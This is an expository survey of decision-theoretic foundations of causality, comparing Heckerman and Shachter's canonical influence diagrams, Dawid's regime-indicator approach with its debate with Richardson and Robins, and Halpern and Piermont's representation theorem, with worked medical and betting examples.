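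The opposite failure occurs in the bet on a fair coin. The bet is a cause of winning, but a diagram that contains only the bet and whether the person wins needs no arc, because the two are independent. Adding the coin to the diagram removes the failure, because winning is then a deterministic function of the bet and the coin and has an arc from each.

In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter repaired the second failure by having the decision maker add arcs until every chance variable was unresponsive to her decisions in states limited by its parents. They called the result a causal influence diagram. The repair adds an arc from the bet to winning but doesn't remove superfluous arcs, such as the one from smoking to the heart. The 1994 paper also gives a condition meant to rule out superfluous arcs, but the proof uses the claim about conditional independence that Heckerman and Shachter dropped a year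 later.

### Direct and atomic interventions

Canonical form requires a definition of intervention, which Heckerman and Shachter build from unresponsiveness. They use the term "direct intervention" for a group of decisions, I, that acts on certain chance variables, X, in the following way:

- every variable in X is responsive to I, and
- every chance variable is unresponsive to I in states limited by X.

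The first condition means that the decisions can change each variable in X. The second means that they can change other variables only by changing X. If the decision maker has decisions outside I, both conditions compare acts that agree on those decisions.

The doctor's recommendation is a direct intervention on "taken". Suppose she can also pay the patient to take the drug. A small payment may be a direct intervention too. But if the payment is large, he might spend it on better health care, which could change whether he recovers even if he would have taken the drug anyway. The payment would then fail the second condition.

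An atomic intervention on a variable x is a decision, written x̂, that is a direct intervention on x alone. Its values are "idle" and set(x), as before. The recommendation is not an atomic intervention on "taken", because some patients ignore it.

Pearl uses atomic interventions to give his graphs their causal meaning. Shachter and Heckerman point out that in 1993 he described the atomic intervention "without definition". They object that people cannot recognize one unless they already know something about causes. Suppose someone wants to know whether wealth causes happiness, and can make a person wealthy by giving her a large sum of stolen money and telling her that it is stolen. The gift is an atomic intervention on wealth if she does not care where money comes from, but not if she does, because then it also affects her happiness directly. One must therefore know whether the gift is a direct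 cause of happiness before one can classify it.

The doctor faces the same difficulty if she can give the drug without the patient's knowledge. Giving it secretly is a direct intervention on "taken" if the drug works chemically and has no placebo effect. If it works only as a placebo, a patient who doesn't know he took it gets no benefit, so the secrecy changes whether he recovers. A shorter 1995 paper by Heckerman and Shachter adds the case of a doctor who physically forces the patient to take the drug, which may make his condition worse.

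In *Why did they do that?*, Shachter and Heckerman note that people often have no pure intervention to choose. A patient would like to set her disease to "false" with no side effects, but rarely can. They compare such wishes to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for money and receives it as an insurance payment for his son's death.

The definition gives the decision maker a question to ask about a proposed intervention. In the stolen money case, she asks whether happiness could differ between two acts that result in the same wealth. She can't answer this without knowing how people feel about stolen money.

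Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replies to a similar proposal by Dawid, who also adds intervention nodes to a graph. Pearl recalls that he used such nodes himself in the early 1990s, when statisticians distrusted causal language, but soon gave them up. He thought they were redundant, because one needs the causal information in the original graph to say what an intervention does. He reads an arrow from x to y as meaning that y "listens to" x, and he considers this relation more basic than intervention. It also covers causes that no one can manipulate. He wants to say that the moon causes tides without having to imagine a way to move the moon, which the decision-based definition would require.

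If Pearl is right, the stolen money is not a problem for his account, because people would first work out what happiness depends on and then use that knowledge to judge whether the gift is atomic. The disagreement is therefore about which idea, cause or decision, people should use to explain the other.

### Mapping variables

In the doctor's table, each state specifies what would happen under each recommendation. A state is therefore a function from acts to consequences. Heckerman and Shachter break this function into smaller ones, which they call mapping variables. The values of a mapping variable X(Y) are the possible functions from Y to X. For example, taken(recommendation) has the values complier, defier, always-taker and never-taker, and cured(taken) has the values helped, hurt, always cured and never cured.

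If Y has *a* values and X has *c*, then X(Y) can have up to *c* to the power *a* values, because each value of Y can be paired with any value of X. Two recommendations and two responses give 2² = 4 functions, while three doses of a drug and five degrees of recovery give 5³ = 125.

Anyone who knows the values of Y and the mapping variable X(Y) also knows the value of X. For instance, a complier whose doctor recommends the drug takes it. The mapping variable contains all the uncertainty about how X depends on Y. The shorter 1995 paper by Heckerman and Shachter uses the example of an inverter, an electronic component that turns a low input voltage into a high output voltage and the reverse. The mapping variable from input to output describes the condition of the inverter. A broken one might give a low output whatever the input.

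Mapping variables require more probabilities than ordinary arcs do. A doctor normally needs two numbers to describe how patients respond to her recommendation, such as a probability of 0.75 that a patient takes the drug if she recommends it and 0.25 if she advises against it. Describing the proportions of the four patient types (compliers, always-takers, never-takers and defiers) takes three numbers, since the four proportions sum to one. The original two numbers do not determine these three, because they fit both a population with 50% compliers, 25% always-takers and 25% never-takers and one with 75% compliers and 25% defiers.

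Another difficulty arises when Y contains chance variables. Suppose the recommendation is the doctor's only decision and the patient is an always-taker who recovers. He takes the drug whatever the doctor recommends, so the state does not determine whether he would recover without it, and he might be either "helped" or "always cured". The two mapping variables have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, but the table contains only 12 possible states, because the four kinds of always-taker correspond to only two states, as do the four kinds of never-taker. This conflicts with Savage's requirement that an act and a state together fix every chance variable.

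Heckerman and Shachter solve the problem by requiring an atomic intervention on each chance variable in Y. If the doctor can secretly give the drug or secretly withhold it, then in every state some acts lead to the drug being taken and others do not. Each of the 16 combinations is then a separate state. The intervention can be imaginary, like the gene therapy.

With these interventions available, X is unresponsive to D in states limited by Y exactly when X(Y) is unresponsive to D. That is, the decisions cannot change X without changing Y exactly when they cannot change how X depends on Y. This gives a second definition of cause, in which C is a set of causes for x if it is a minimal set such that the decisions cannot change x(C).

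### Canonical form

An influence diagram is in canonical form if it meets two conditions:

- every chance variable that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of at least one decision (one can reach it from a decision by following the arcs), and
- every chance variable that is a descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents.

It follows that all the uncertainty in the diagram sits in variables that the decisions cannot change. Heckerman and Shachter give an algorithm that produces such a diagram for any problem in their framework:

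1. Draw a node for each decision variable and each chance variable.
2. Put the chance variables in an order in which the unresponsive ones come first.
3. Go through the responsive variables in that order. For each one, find a set of causes among the decisions and the earlier chance variables, and add a mapping variable from those causes to the variable. Draw arcs to the variable from its causes and from its mapping variable, and make it a deterministic function of them.
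4. Decide which of the unresponsive variables, including the new mapping variables, are independent of one another, and draw arcs for the dependencies that remain.

Step 3 always succeeds because the full set of decisions contains a set of causes for any responsive variable. The shorter 1995 paper misprints "responsive" as "unresponsive" in this step.

In the doctor's problem, suppose she can make a recommendation and can also secretly intervene on whether the patient takes the drug. The chance variables are genotype, "taken" and "cured". Genotype is unresponsive, so it comes first. The causes of "taken" are the recommendation and the secret intervention, so she adds the mapping variable taken(recommendation, intervention). This variable still has only four values, because patients can differ only in what they do when the intervention is idle. The cause of "cured" is "taken", so she adds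 cured(taken). In step 4 she draws arcs from genotype to both mapping variables if she thinks the gene affects how patients react to advice and to the drug. She draws no arc between the mapping variables if she thinks they are independent given genotype.

This diagram has no arc from the recommendation to "cured". The ordinary diagram needed that arc to show a dependence that now runs through genotype and the mapping variables. If she left genotype out, she would represent the dependence with an arc between the two mapping variables.

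The algorithm also handles the coin bet correctly. Winning is responsive to the bet, so it must be a descendant of the bet and needs a mapping variable. This variable has two values, "wins only with heads" and "wins only with tails", which correspond to the two sides of the coin. The algorithm therefore adds the coin to the diagram even if the decision maker left it out.

A problem can have more than one canonical form, because a variable can have more than one set of causes. If the recommendation is the doctor's only decision, she cannot use cured(taken), so Heckerman and Shachter use cured(recommendation) instead. "Taken" and "cured" then each have an arc from the recommendation, with no arc between them. The two mapping variables are now dependent. For example, the doctor considers it impossible for an always-taker to recover only if she recommends the drug (state 13). The diagram gives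 correct answers to every question about the recommendation, but its arcs do not show that the recommendation works through the drug.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), a paper about AI systems that pursue an objective, makes a similar criticism. It presents two diagrams of the same situation, both in canonical form, but only one correctly shows whether an agent would gain from controlling a certain variable. Both diagrams show the same effects of the decision, but they imply different results if someone controlled that variable directly. In the decision-based account, the remedy is to add that intervention to the list of decisions, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

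### Pearl's equations as a special case

Suppose that the decision maker has exactly one atomic intervention x̂ for each chance variable x, and no other decisions. Suppose also that she has a directed acyclic graph of the chance variables in which the parents of each x, together with x̂, are a set of causes for x. Heckerman and Shachter prove that she can then describe all the relationships with one equation for each variable:

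x = f(Pa(x), x̂, x(Pa(x), x̂)).

The function f gives x the chosen value whenever x̂ sets one. To prove this, one runs the algorithm with parents ordered before their children. Step 3 produces one such equation each time.

Pearl's structural equation has the same form, x = f(Pa(x), x̂, ε), with the disturbance ε in place of the mapping variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) therefore describes canonical form as a decision-theoretic version of the model Pearl uses for counterfactuals.

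Pearl's disturbance ε stands for whatever the investigator has left out. The theorem gives it a definite meaning as a mapping variable, which lists the ways x could depend on its causes. The decision maker can assign probabilities to these ways. Pearl also requires disturbances to be "exogenous", which here means unresponsive to the decisions.

Mapping variables can depend on one another, but disturbances in Pearl's model must be independent. Independent disturbances make it possible to read conditional independence directly from the causal graph. Heckerman and Shachter show that adding hidden common causes to account for the dependencies among mapping variables turns any canonical-form diagram into a structural equation model. The two representations can therefore describe the same problems.

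The strong assumption that every variable has its own atomic intervention fails for the cylinder of gas, where no one can set both the pressure and the volume at once. A decision maker can still use the decision-based definition with either intervention alone, but the theorem does not apply to the two variables together.

### Thirteen, fifteen and thirty-one probabilities

Heckerman and Shachter argue that canonical form is also more economical than Pearl's models. They compare three encodings of the doctor's problem with two genotypes. The second is a "functional model", which Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994 and in which disturbances can depend on one another.

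| Encoding | Genotype | Response to advice | Response to drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical form | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 13 |
| Functional model without genotype | none | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 15 |
| Structural equation model | 1 | 15 | 15 | 31 |

In canonical form, the doctor needs one probability for the genotype. Each mapping variable has four values, so she needs three probabilities for it given each genotype.

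The functional model leaves genotype out and lets the patient's response to the drug depend directly on his response to advice. The doctor needs three probabilities for the four kinds of response to advice and, for each kind, three more for the response to the drug.

In the structural equation model, genotype is a parent of both "taken" and "cured". The disturbance for "taken" must specify what the patient would do for every combination of recommendation and genotype. There are four combinations and two possible responses to each, so the disturbance has 2⁴ = 16 possible values, and specifying its distribution requires 15 probabilities. The same holds for "cured".

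The extra probabilities in the structural equation model describe what the same patient would have done with a different genotype, which would matter to someone considering gene therapy. The canonical form omits them because the doctor cannot change the genotype. Heckerman and Shachter had this kind of simplification in mind when they recommended reasoning about causes locally.

Canonical form's advantage over the functional model is smaller and depends on the example. With three genotypes, canonical form would need 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 probabilities, the functional model would still need 15, and the structural equation model would need 128. But canonical form keeps genotype in the diagram, so a doctor who tests for the gene can use the result.

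### The value of information and of control

The value of information about a variable is the amount a decision maker would gain by observing it just before she decides. *Agent Incentives* traces the concept to a 1966 paper by Howard. The value is never negative, and no test of the variable can be worth more, since a test cannot reveal more about the variable than observing it directly.

A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot calculate the value of information for lung cancer, because lung cancer is responsive to her decision, so no one can observe it before she decides. She can calculate this value for the mapping variable from smoking to lung cancer, which is unresponsive to her decision. No one can observe the mapping variable directly, but a test of how susceptible her lung tissue is to smoke could give her some information about it. The value of information is the most she should pay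 for that test. Howard designed an earlier version of canonical form for this kind of calculation.

Suppose a doctor can give a drug or withhold it and cares only about recovery. She thinks a patient has a probability of 0.4 of being helped by the drug, 0.1 of being hurt, 0.3 of recovering either way and 0.2 of not recovering either way. If she gives the drug, he recovers with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If she knew which type he was, she would withhold the drug if it would hurt him, and the probability would be 0.8. The information is therefore worth 0.1 recoveries per patient.

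Shachter and Heckerman later used the same tools to distinguish three ways in which a variable could take a desirable value. For example, a person could choose to pay no income tax, whatever her income. This is an atomic intervention on the tax, and they call its benefit the value of do. She could instead set the tax rate, and so choose how her tax depends on her income. This is an atomic intervention on the mapping variable from income to tax, and they call its benefit the value of control. Or she could learn that she will pay no tax, which may be bad news because it suggests that she has lost her job. They call the benefit of this the value of revelation.

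For the firm with the sales forecast, forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" is worth nothing, because the forecast would no longer contain any information. But controlling how the forecast depends on demand could be worth as much as knowing demand in advance. The three values are equal in some cases, for example when exposure to a disease affects health only by causing infection.

### What would have happened

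A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, given what she actually did and observed. Individuals and courts both ask such questions. Shachter and Heckerman observe that people are most likely to ask them after a bad outcome, and that they often learn to make better decisions by doing so.

To answer a counterfactual question, Heckerman and Shachter start with a diagram in canonical form and make a second copy of the decisions and all the responsive variables. The first copy represents what actually happened, and the second what would have happened under the other act. They do not copy the unresponsive variables, because these are the same under every act. They enter the observations in the first copy and the alternative act in the second, then calculate the answer using ordinary probability. Balke and Pearl published a similar method in 1994.

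Suppose a doctor recommended a drug, and her patient took it and recovered. Would he have recovered if she had advised against it? Assume half of patients are compliers, a quarter are always-takers and a quarter are never-takers. The drug's effects have the same probabilities as before and are independent of these types. No one intervenes secretly in either copy.

Because the patient took the drug, he is not a never-taker. Because he took it and recovered, he is neither "hurt" nor "never cured". Four possibilities remain:

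| Type of patient | Probability beforehand | Probability given what happened | Recovers if she advises against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier, helped | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.200 | 8/21 | no |
| Complier, always cured | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.150 | 6/21 | yes |
| Always-taker, helped | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.100 | 4/21 | yes |
| Always-taker, always cured | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 3/21 | yes |

The probabilities in the second column add up to 0.525, and dividing each by this total gives the third column. The patient would have recovered in the last three cases, so the answer is 6/21 + 4/21 + 3/21 = 13/21, or about 0.62.

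Suppose a second doctor assigns different probabilities to the effects of the drug: 0.3 for helped, 0 for hurt, 0.4 for always cured and 0.3 for never cured. Everything else is the same. The four rows of the table then have probabilities 6/21, 8/21, 3/21 and 4/21, so her answer is 15/21 = 5/7, or about 0.71.

The two doctors nevertheless make the same predictions for every act. Both think that a patient recovers with probability 0.7 if he takes the drug and 0.4 if he does not. If they recommend it, three quarters of patients take it, and the probability of recovery is

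0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625.

If they advise against it, only the always-takers take it, and the probability is

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.475.

The doctors would also agree about the results of secretly giving the drug to everyone or withholding it from everyone. So no randomized trial, however large, could show which doctor is right about the counterfactual.

The predictions establish only that "helped" and "always cured" add up to 0.7 and that "hurt" and "always cured" add up to 0.4. The share of patients whom the drug hurts could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Depending on that share, the answer to the counterfactual question ranges from 3/7 to 5/7, even if the doctors are certain about the types of compliance. So a person can know the probability of every outcome under every act and still not know what would have happened in a particular case. Pearl considers the exclusion of such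 questions a drawback of Dawid's approach.

The doctors' disagreement does not affect which of these acts they should choose, but it can affect other decisions. The first doctor should be willing to pay for a test that identifies patients whom the drug would hurt, while the second should not, because she believes there are no such patients.

It can also matter if the illness returns. Heckerman and Shachter (1994) point out that a counterfactual calculation can serve as a forecast if the relationships in the model stay the same over time. If the patient's type has not changed, the first doctor now puts his probability of recovery at 13/21 if she advises against the drug, and the second doctor puts it at 5/7. Records of patients who fell ill twice and received different advice could then show which doctor was closer to the truth.

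## Causal effects as a comparison of imposed and natural regimes

Like Heckerman and Shachter, Philip Dawid, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, starts with a person who has to choose an act. He compares what happens when someone imposes a treatment with what happens when nobody interferes. He uses neither counterfactuals nor states of the world that fix every consequence. On his account, the two doctors who disagreed about what would have happened to a patient have the same causal model, because they made the same predictions for every act.

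### One distribution for each act

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses the example of a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins. Her decision is the cause, as in the agency theories of causation he cites from philosophy. It has no probability distribution because she will make it herself. The effect is the length of the headache, a random variable that she cannot control directly. She has two hypothetical distributions for that length, P₁ if she takes the aspirins and P₀ if she does not.

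She needs only these two distributions to choose. If she can assign a number to how bad a headache of any given length would be, she calculates the expected badness under P₁ and under P₀ and picks the act with the lower value. Dawid calls the difference between the means of P₁ and P₀ the average causal effect, but he regards it as only one possible summary. Someone who dislikes uncertainty could also compare the variances.

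In Heckerman and Shachter's framework, each state would fix how long this headache lasts both with and without aspirin. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, shows why a decision maker can ignore the relation between the two lengths. Let the logarithm of the length be μ₁ + E₁ with aspirin and μ₀ + E₀ without it, where E₁ and E₀ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Their correlation can be anything from −1 to 1 without changing P₁ or P₀.

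Suppose aspirin lowers the mean headache duration by one standard deviation. If the correlation between a headache's duration with aspirin and its duration without it is 1, aspirin shortens every headache. If the correlation is 0, aspirin lengthens about 24% of headaches, and if it is −1, about 31%. No data could show which correlation is right, because nobody can both take aspirin and not take it for the same headache. The person's best choice doesn't depend on the correlation, since P₁ and P₀, the distributions of duration with and without aspirin, are the same in all three cases.

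Dawid's account excludes some causes that Heckerman and Shachter's includes, such as the bet on a fair coin. Heckerman and Shachter count the bet as a cause of winning because in each state the other bet would change the result. Dawid finds no effect because the probability of winning is 1/2 under either bet. He discusses a related case in which a person decides whether to carry an umbrella. Her choice changes how much the rain bothers her but not the probability of rain, and he doubts that this is properly a causal problem.

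The bet is harder to set aside, because it determines who wins once the coin has landed. Dawid can express this by adding the coin to the model. Given heads, the probability of winning is then 1 under one bet and 0 under the other. Heckerman and Shachter's definition identifies the bet as a cause even if winning is the only chance variable. A bettor who cannot learn anything about the coin can leave it out of Dawid's model without loss, since she has no reason to prefer either bet. If she could buy a glimpse of the coin, she would have to include the coin in the model to work out what the glimpse was worth.

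### Three regimes

A decision maker usually doesn't know her hypothetical distributions and has to infer them from data about other people. Dawid thinks that most of what statisticians call causal inference is this task, and that "assisted decision making" would be a better name for it. The task is difficult because the data often come from people whose treatment nobody imposed, while the decision maker wants to know what will happen if she imposes one.

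To connect the two situations, Dawid introduces a regime indicator, F. For a treatment that a patient either receives or does not, it has three values:

- F = 1: someone gives the patient the treatment.
- F = 0: someone withholds it.
- F = idle: no one intervenes, and treatment depends on whatever it normally depends on.

A second variable, T, records the treatment that the patient actually receives. If F is 1 or 0, T takes the same value. If F is idle, T is random. With S for severity and Y for recovery, the hospital example looks like this:

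| | Idle (the records) | Everyone gets the drug | No one gets the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of severe cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery with the drug | 0.58 | 0.70 | |
| Recovery without it | 0.62 | | 0.50 |
| Severe cases: with / without | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mild cases: with / without | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A doctor could read her forecasts straight off the records if

Y ⊥ F | T,

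which means "Y is independent of F given T". For patients who receive a certain treatment, the probability of recovery would then be the same whether someone imposed that treatment or it came about naturally. The condition fails here, because patients who take the drug recover with probability 0.58 in the records but 0.70 if everyone gets it.

Two other conditions hold:

S ⊥ F and Y ⊥ F | (T, S).

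The first means that the share of severe cases is the same in all three regimes. The second means that, among patients with the same severity and the same treatment, recovery does not depend on how they came to receive that treatment. Together they justify the earlier forecast of 0.70, which combined the recovery rates within each group with the shares of severe and mild cases in the whole population.

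In the other version of the story, S is blood pressure a week after treatment. The condition on T and S together still holds, but S ⊥ F fails, because 80% of patients have high readings if everyone takes the drug and 20% do if no one takes it. Y ⊥ F | T is true here, so the doctor can use the overall recovery rates in the records without adjustment.

Since F is not random, "independent of F" cannot have its usual meaning. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2015) defines an extended conditional independence, which requires the relevant probabilities to be the same at every value of F. Statisticians already use this idea in other settings. In a sample from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean, for example, the gap between the largest and smallest values has the same distribution whatever the mean is, although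 the mean is a fixed number.

Constantinou and Dawid prove that, under suitable technical assumptions, the extended version obeys the same algebraic rules as ordinary conditional independence, so one can derive new conditions mechanically from old ones. In the blood pressure example, S ⊥ F | T and Y ⊥ F | (T, S) imply Y ⊥ F | T.

### What the arrows mean

Dawid draws these conditions as an augmented graph, a directed acyclic graph with an extra square node for the regime indicator. The simplest is F → T → Y. Each random variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so the missing arrow from F to Y encodes Y ⊥ F | T.

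In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, a reply to Pearl, Dawid (2022) compares this graph with F → T ← Y. The second graph encodes Y ⊥ F, so imposing a treatment does not change the distribution of Y, as one would expect if T had no effect on Y. Without F, the graphs reduce to T → Y and T ← Y, which no amount of data from the idle regime could distinguish.

Pearl considers intervention nodes redundant. Dawid answers that Pearl's own graphs contain them implicitly, because Pearl assumes that each variable depends on its parents in the same way whether the parents' values arose naturally or were set by intervention. Dawid thinks they agree on this. He prefers to draw the nodes because people are then more likely to examine the assumption, and because he can leave out interventions that make no sense. Pearl also objects that someone would have to judge whether the assumptions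 hold for every decision variable. Dawid replies that of course they must, and that Pearl's graphs require the same.

The doctor's recommendation makes a richer example. Let Z be the recommendation that appears in the records, T whether the patient takes the drug, Y whether he recovers, and U anything else that affects both T and Y, such as a gene. The augmented graph has arrows to T from Z, U and F, and arrows to Y from T and U. Statisticians call Z an instrumental variable. The graph encodes four conditions:

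1. (Z, U) ⊥ F. Giving or withholding the drug does not change how often each combination of recommendation and gene occurs.
2. U ⊥ Z | F. The recommendation carries no information about the gene.
3. Y ⊥ Z | (T, U, F). Among patients with the same gene and treatment, recovery does not depend on the recommendation. This is the exclusion restriction.
4. Y ⊥ F | (T, U). Among those same patients, recovery does not depend on whether someone imposed the treatment.

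The second and third conditions, applied to the idle regime alone, are standard assumptions for analyzing observational data. Dawid attributes the causal content to the first and fourth because only they connect the idle regime to the other two. Without them, no one could use records of what patients did on their own to forecast the results of giving everyone the drug.

Heckerman and Shachter express the exclusion restriction differently, by comparing two recommendations to the same patient in the same state. Their version can hold even if recovery depends on the recommendation conditional on treatment alone, as in the example with compliers and always-takers. Dawid deals with that dependence by also conditioning on U. Given a patient's type and whether he took the drug, the recommendation provides no further information about recovery.

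Dawid gives the arrows no causal meaning beyond the conditions they encode. The arrow from Z to T, for example, does not mean that the recommendation influences whether the patient takes the drug. All four conditions could hold if patients ignored their doctors and both the recommendation and the patient's behavior depended on whether the local pharmacy stocked the drug.

### Why other people's outcomes are relevant

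The 2020 paper is mainly about how to justify such conditions. Dawid begins with exchangeability, which he takes from Bruno de Finetti. The aspirin taker regards the outcomes of a group of people as exchangeable if reordering the people would not change her joint probabilities for the outcomes. De Finetti proved that she can then treat the outcomes as independent draws from a single unknown distribution, if the group could in principle grow without limit. If the group is large, she can estimate the distribution closely.

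Suppose everyone in the group has taken aspirin, and she would consider her own headache exchangeable with theirs if she took it too. She can then use the distribution of their outcomes as her P₁. She can get P₀ in the same way from a group of people who did not take aspirin. Dawid calls this assumption post-treatment exchangeability.

Whether she can reasonably regard the outcomes as exchangeable depends on what she knows. Knowing that evening headaches last longer than morning ones rules this out only if she also knows who had which. She might also use her own past headaches instead of other people's and arrive at a different P₁. Dawid concludes that there is no objective P₁ for her to discover. In this respect his account is as personal as Heckerman and Shachter's, although large amounts of data constrain it more directly.

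Often other people have decided who takes the aspirin. The decision-maker can then consider the members of the group as they were before treatment, and imagine giving aspirin to all of them or to none. If she would regard their outcomes as exchangeable in both cases, she has what Dawid calls pre-treatment exchangeability. He also assumes that the distribution of a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. This assumption does not hold for vaccines, for example, because one person's vaccination can protect another.

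Pre-treatment exchangeability does not guarantee the post-treatment kind, because the people who end up taking aspirin may differ from those who don't. To describe the difference, Dawid separates the intention to treat someone from the intervention that treats her. The intended treatment is the one she would receive in the idle regime, and it is already settled before anyone intervenes. One can therefore ask what would happen if someone prevented a patient from taking a drug that she was about to take. In the hospital example, the probabilities of recovery are:

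| | Patients who would take the drug anyway | Patients who would not | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gives the drug | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Someone withholds it | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points in every column. But the records contain only the recovery rates 0.58 and 0.62, because every patient in the idle regime gets the intended treatment. The two rates therefore come from different patients as well as different treatments.

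Dawid calls the assignment of treatment ignorable if, once someone has imposed a treatment, the intended treatment gives no information about the outcome. In the table, the first two columns would then be identical. A doctor could reason as follows:

P(recovers | takes the drug, idle) = P(recovers | would take it anyway, someone gives it) = P(recovers | someone gives it).

The first step, which Dawid calls distributional consistency, assumes that giving the drug to someone who was going to take it anyway makes no difference. The second is ignorability. Together they give Y ⊥ F | T, the condition that would let the doctor take her forecasts directly from the records.

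No one can test ignorability with those records, because the test would require the missing figures, 0.82 and 0.38. The best reason to believe that ignorability holds is that someone assigned the treatments at random. Even then, the results help a decision maker only if she is exchangeable with the people in the trial. A trial limited to men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches may be of little use to a woman of 20 with a severe headache.

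### Hypothetical and counterfactual questions

Dawid insists that a question about stopping someone from taking a drug she was about to take is not counterfactual, though it may sound so. He reasons that she has not been treated yet and that the supposition contradicts no known fact.

Dawid argues against the potential outcome approach, which gives every person two outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The approach assumes that both exist, although no one can observe more than one of them. He thinks forecasts need only the separate distribution of each outcome. The relation between the two is unknowable, like the correlation in the aspirin example, and so is the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0). Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, adds that the vocabulary causes confusion. He recalls a workshop on "counterfactual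 prediction" that dealt only with forecasts for new patients.

The same objection applies to Heckerman and Shachter's definition of cause, whereas a randomized trial can estimate Dawid's distributions. However, Dawid's approach covers a narrower range of questions. He grants that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable when a court has to judge whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness, but he treats this as a separate problem that needs its own mathematics.

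Dawid's approach can still represent the two doctors' disagreement where it affects a decision. If someone develops a test for patients whom the drug would hurt, its result becomes another variable in the model. The doctors will then assign different probabilities to recovery given a positive result, and data can show which doctor is closer to the truth.

### The exchange with Richardson and Robins

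Richardson and Robins, who work with potential outcomes, show in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) that a slightly revised version of Dawid's account is equivalent to their own single-world intervention graphs. These graphs split each treatment node in two. One half keeps the incoming arrows and represents the treatment a person would naturally receive, which corresponds to Dawid's intended treatment. The other half keeps the outgoing arrows and carries the imposed value, which corresponds to his regime indicator. Each graph covers only one way of imposing the treatments, so it requires no assumptions about how Y(1) and Y(0) are related.

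Their main criticism is that Dawid uses the intended treatment to justify his conditions but drops it from the final graph. They imagine a manufacturer that finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower cholesterol than those who do not. The manufacturer hires a company to confirm this with a randomized trial and makes clear that future business depends on the result. The company alters the measuring software so that the trial agrees with the first study. Y ⊥ F | T then holds, and the graph F → T → Y is the same as it would be if the trial had been honest and the first study sound.

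If the graph includes the intended treatment, one can tell the two situations apart. When other factors influence both supplement use and cholesterol, people who would have taken the supplement anyway tend to have different readings from those who would not, even if the trial gives it to everyone.

Dawid replies that the intended treatment is only one way to argue for Y ⊥ F | T. For example, a diagnostic device may have the same error rates in every hospital. If F stands for the hospital and T for whether the patient has the disease, the condition holds although no one intends any treatment. In the supplement example, he would describe F = 1 in full as giving someone the supplement and measuring her with the altered software. A person considering exactly that, however implausibly, could rely on the first study to predict her reading, but someone who simply wants to take the supplement is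 considering a different intervention.

This answer is consistent, but it relies heavily on a description of the intervention that does not appear in the graph. Heckerman and Shachter's definition would reveal the tampering, because entering the trial could change the reading of someone who would take the supplement either way, and so is not a direct intervention on supplement use. As in the coin bet, the probabilities match although the individual outcomes would differ. Dawid's comparison of distributions can detect this only if the model includes another variable, such as the coin or the intended treatment.

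Richardson and Robins also found a mistake in one of Dawid's proofs. When a problem involves several treatments, it has several regime indicators. Dawid showed that changing any one indicator alone would not affect certain probabilities, and inferred that changing several at once would not affect those probabilities either. To make this inference, he assumed that the indicators were independent of one another. He called the independence "fictitious", since the indicators are not random, and argued that the assumption did no harm.

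The counterexample has two non-random variables. Each can be −2, −1, 1 or 2, but both must have the same sign. One distribution applies when both are negative and another when both are positive. If one variable stays at −1, for example, the other can only be −2 or −1. Changing one variable alone therefore never changes the distribution, but changing both from −2 to 2 does.

Dawid's conclusions survive because a decision maker can usually set each regime indicator freely. Sometimes, though, her earlier choices restrict her later ones. If the first stage of a treatment is one of two operations and the second is removing the stitches, her options at the second stage depend on which operation she performed. Richardson and Robins prove that the conclusions hold even with such restrictions, provided that in every permitted combination she could leave at least one of the imposed treatments idle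 instead.

Dawid accepted the correction and said he was embarrassed, because he had identified the same fallacy in 1979. He repaired the proof by assuming that how some regime indicators are set never restricts how the others can be set. He also noted that Richardson and Robins implicitly rely on a similar assumption, and he corrected several of their proofs. Some of those proofs used an intervention that sets a treatment to the value it would have had anyway, which he considers indistinguishable from the idle regime.

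Both sides accept that their theories are close to equivalent, but they disagree about whether to keep the intended treatment in the graph and whether to use potential outcomes. Dawid considers potential outcomes unnecessary for forecasting, though he concedes that most researchers in the field regard them as fundamental.

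## Recovering causal beliefs from preferences between actions

Heckerman and Shachter ask a decision maker directly what her choices could change. Economists more often infer people's beliefs from their choices. If someone would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads, she presumably thinks that rain is more likely than not. A representation theorem generalizes this kind of inference by showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she held particular beliefs and utilities.

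Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey his axioms chooses as if she assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every consequence, and picked the act with the highest expected utility. He took for granted which consequence follows from each act in each state, so his theorem recovers a person's probabilities but not her beliefs about causes. Several newer theorems aim to recover both.

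### Actions built from interventions

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from Pearl's structural equations. A variable is endogenous if the equations determine its value, and exogenous if its value comes from outside the model. The interest rate is endogenous for a central bank that sets it, but exogenous for a firm deciding whether to borrow. A context gives a value to every exogenous variable. The equations then determine all the other variables, so contexts play the role of states of the world.

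The simplest actions set endogenous variables to chosen values. The action do[Y ← y] sets Y to y, and do[ ] changes nothing. Halpern and Piermont build all other actions from these with the rule "if φ then A else B", where φ is a statement about the values of any of the variables. For example, the firm could consider the action "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow $1,000,000; otherwise do nothing".

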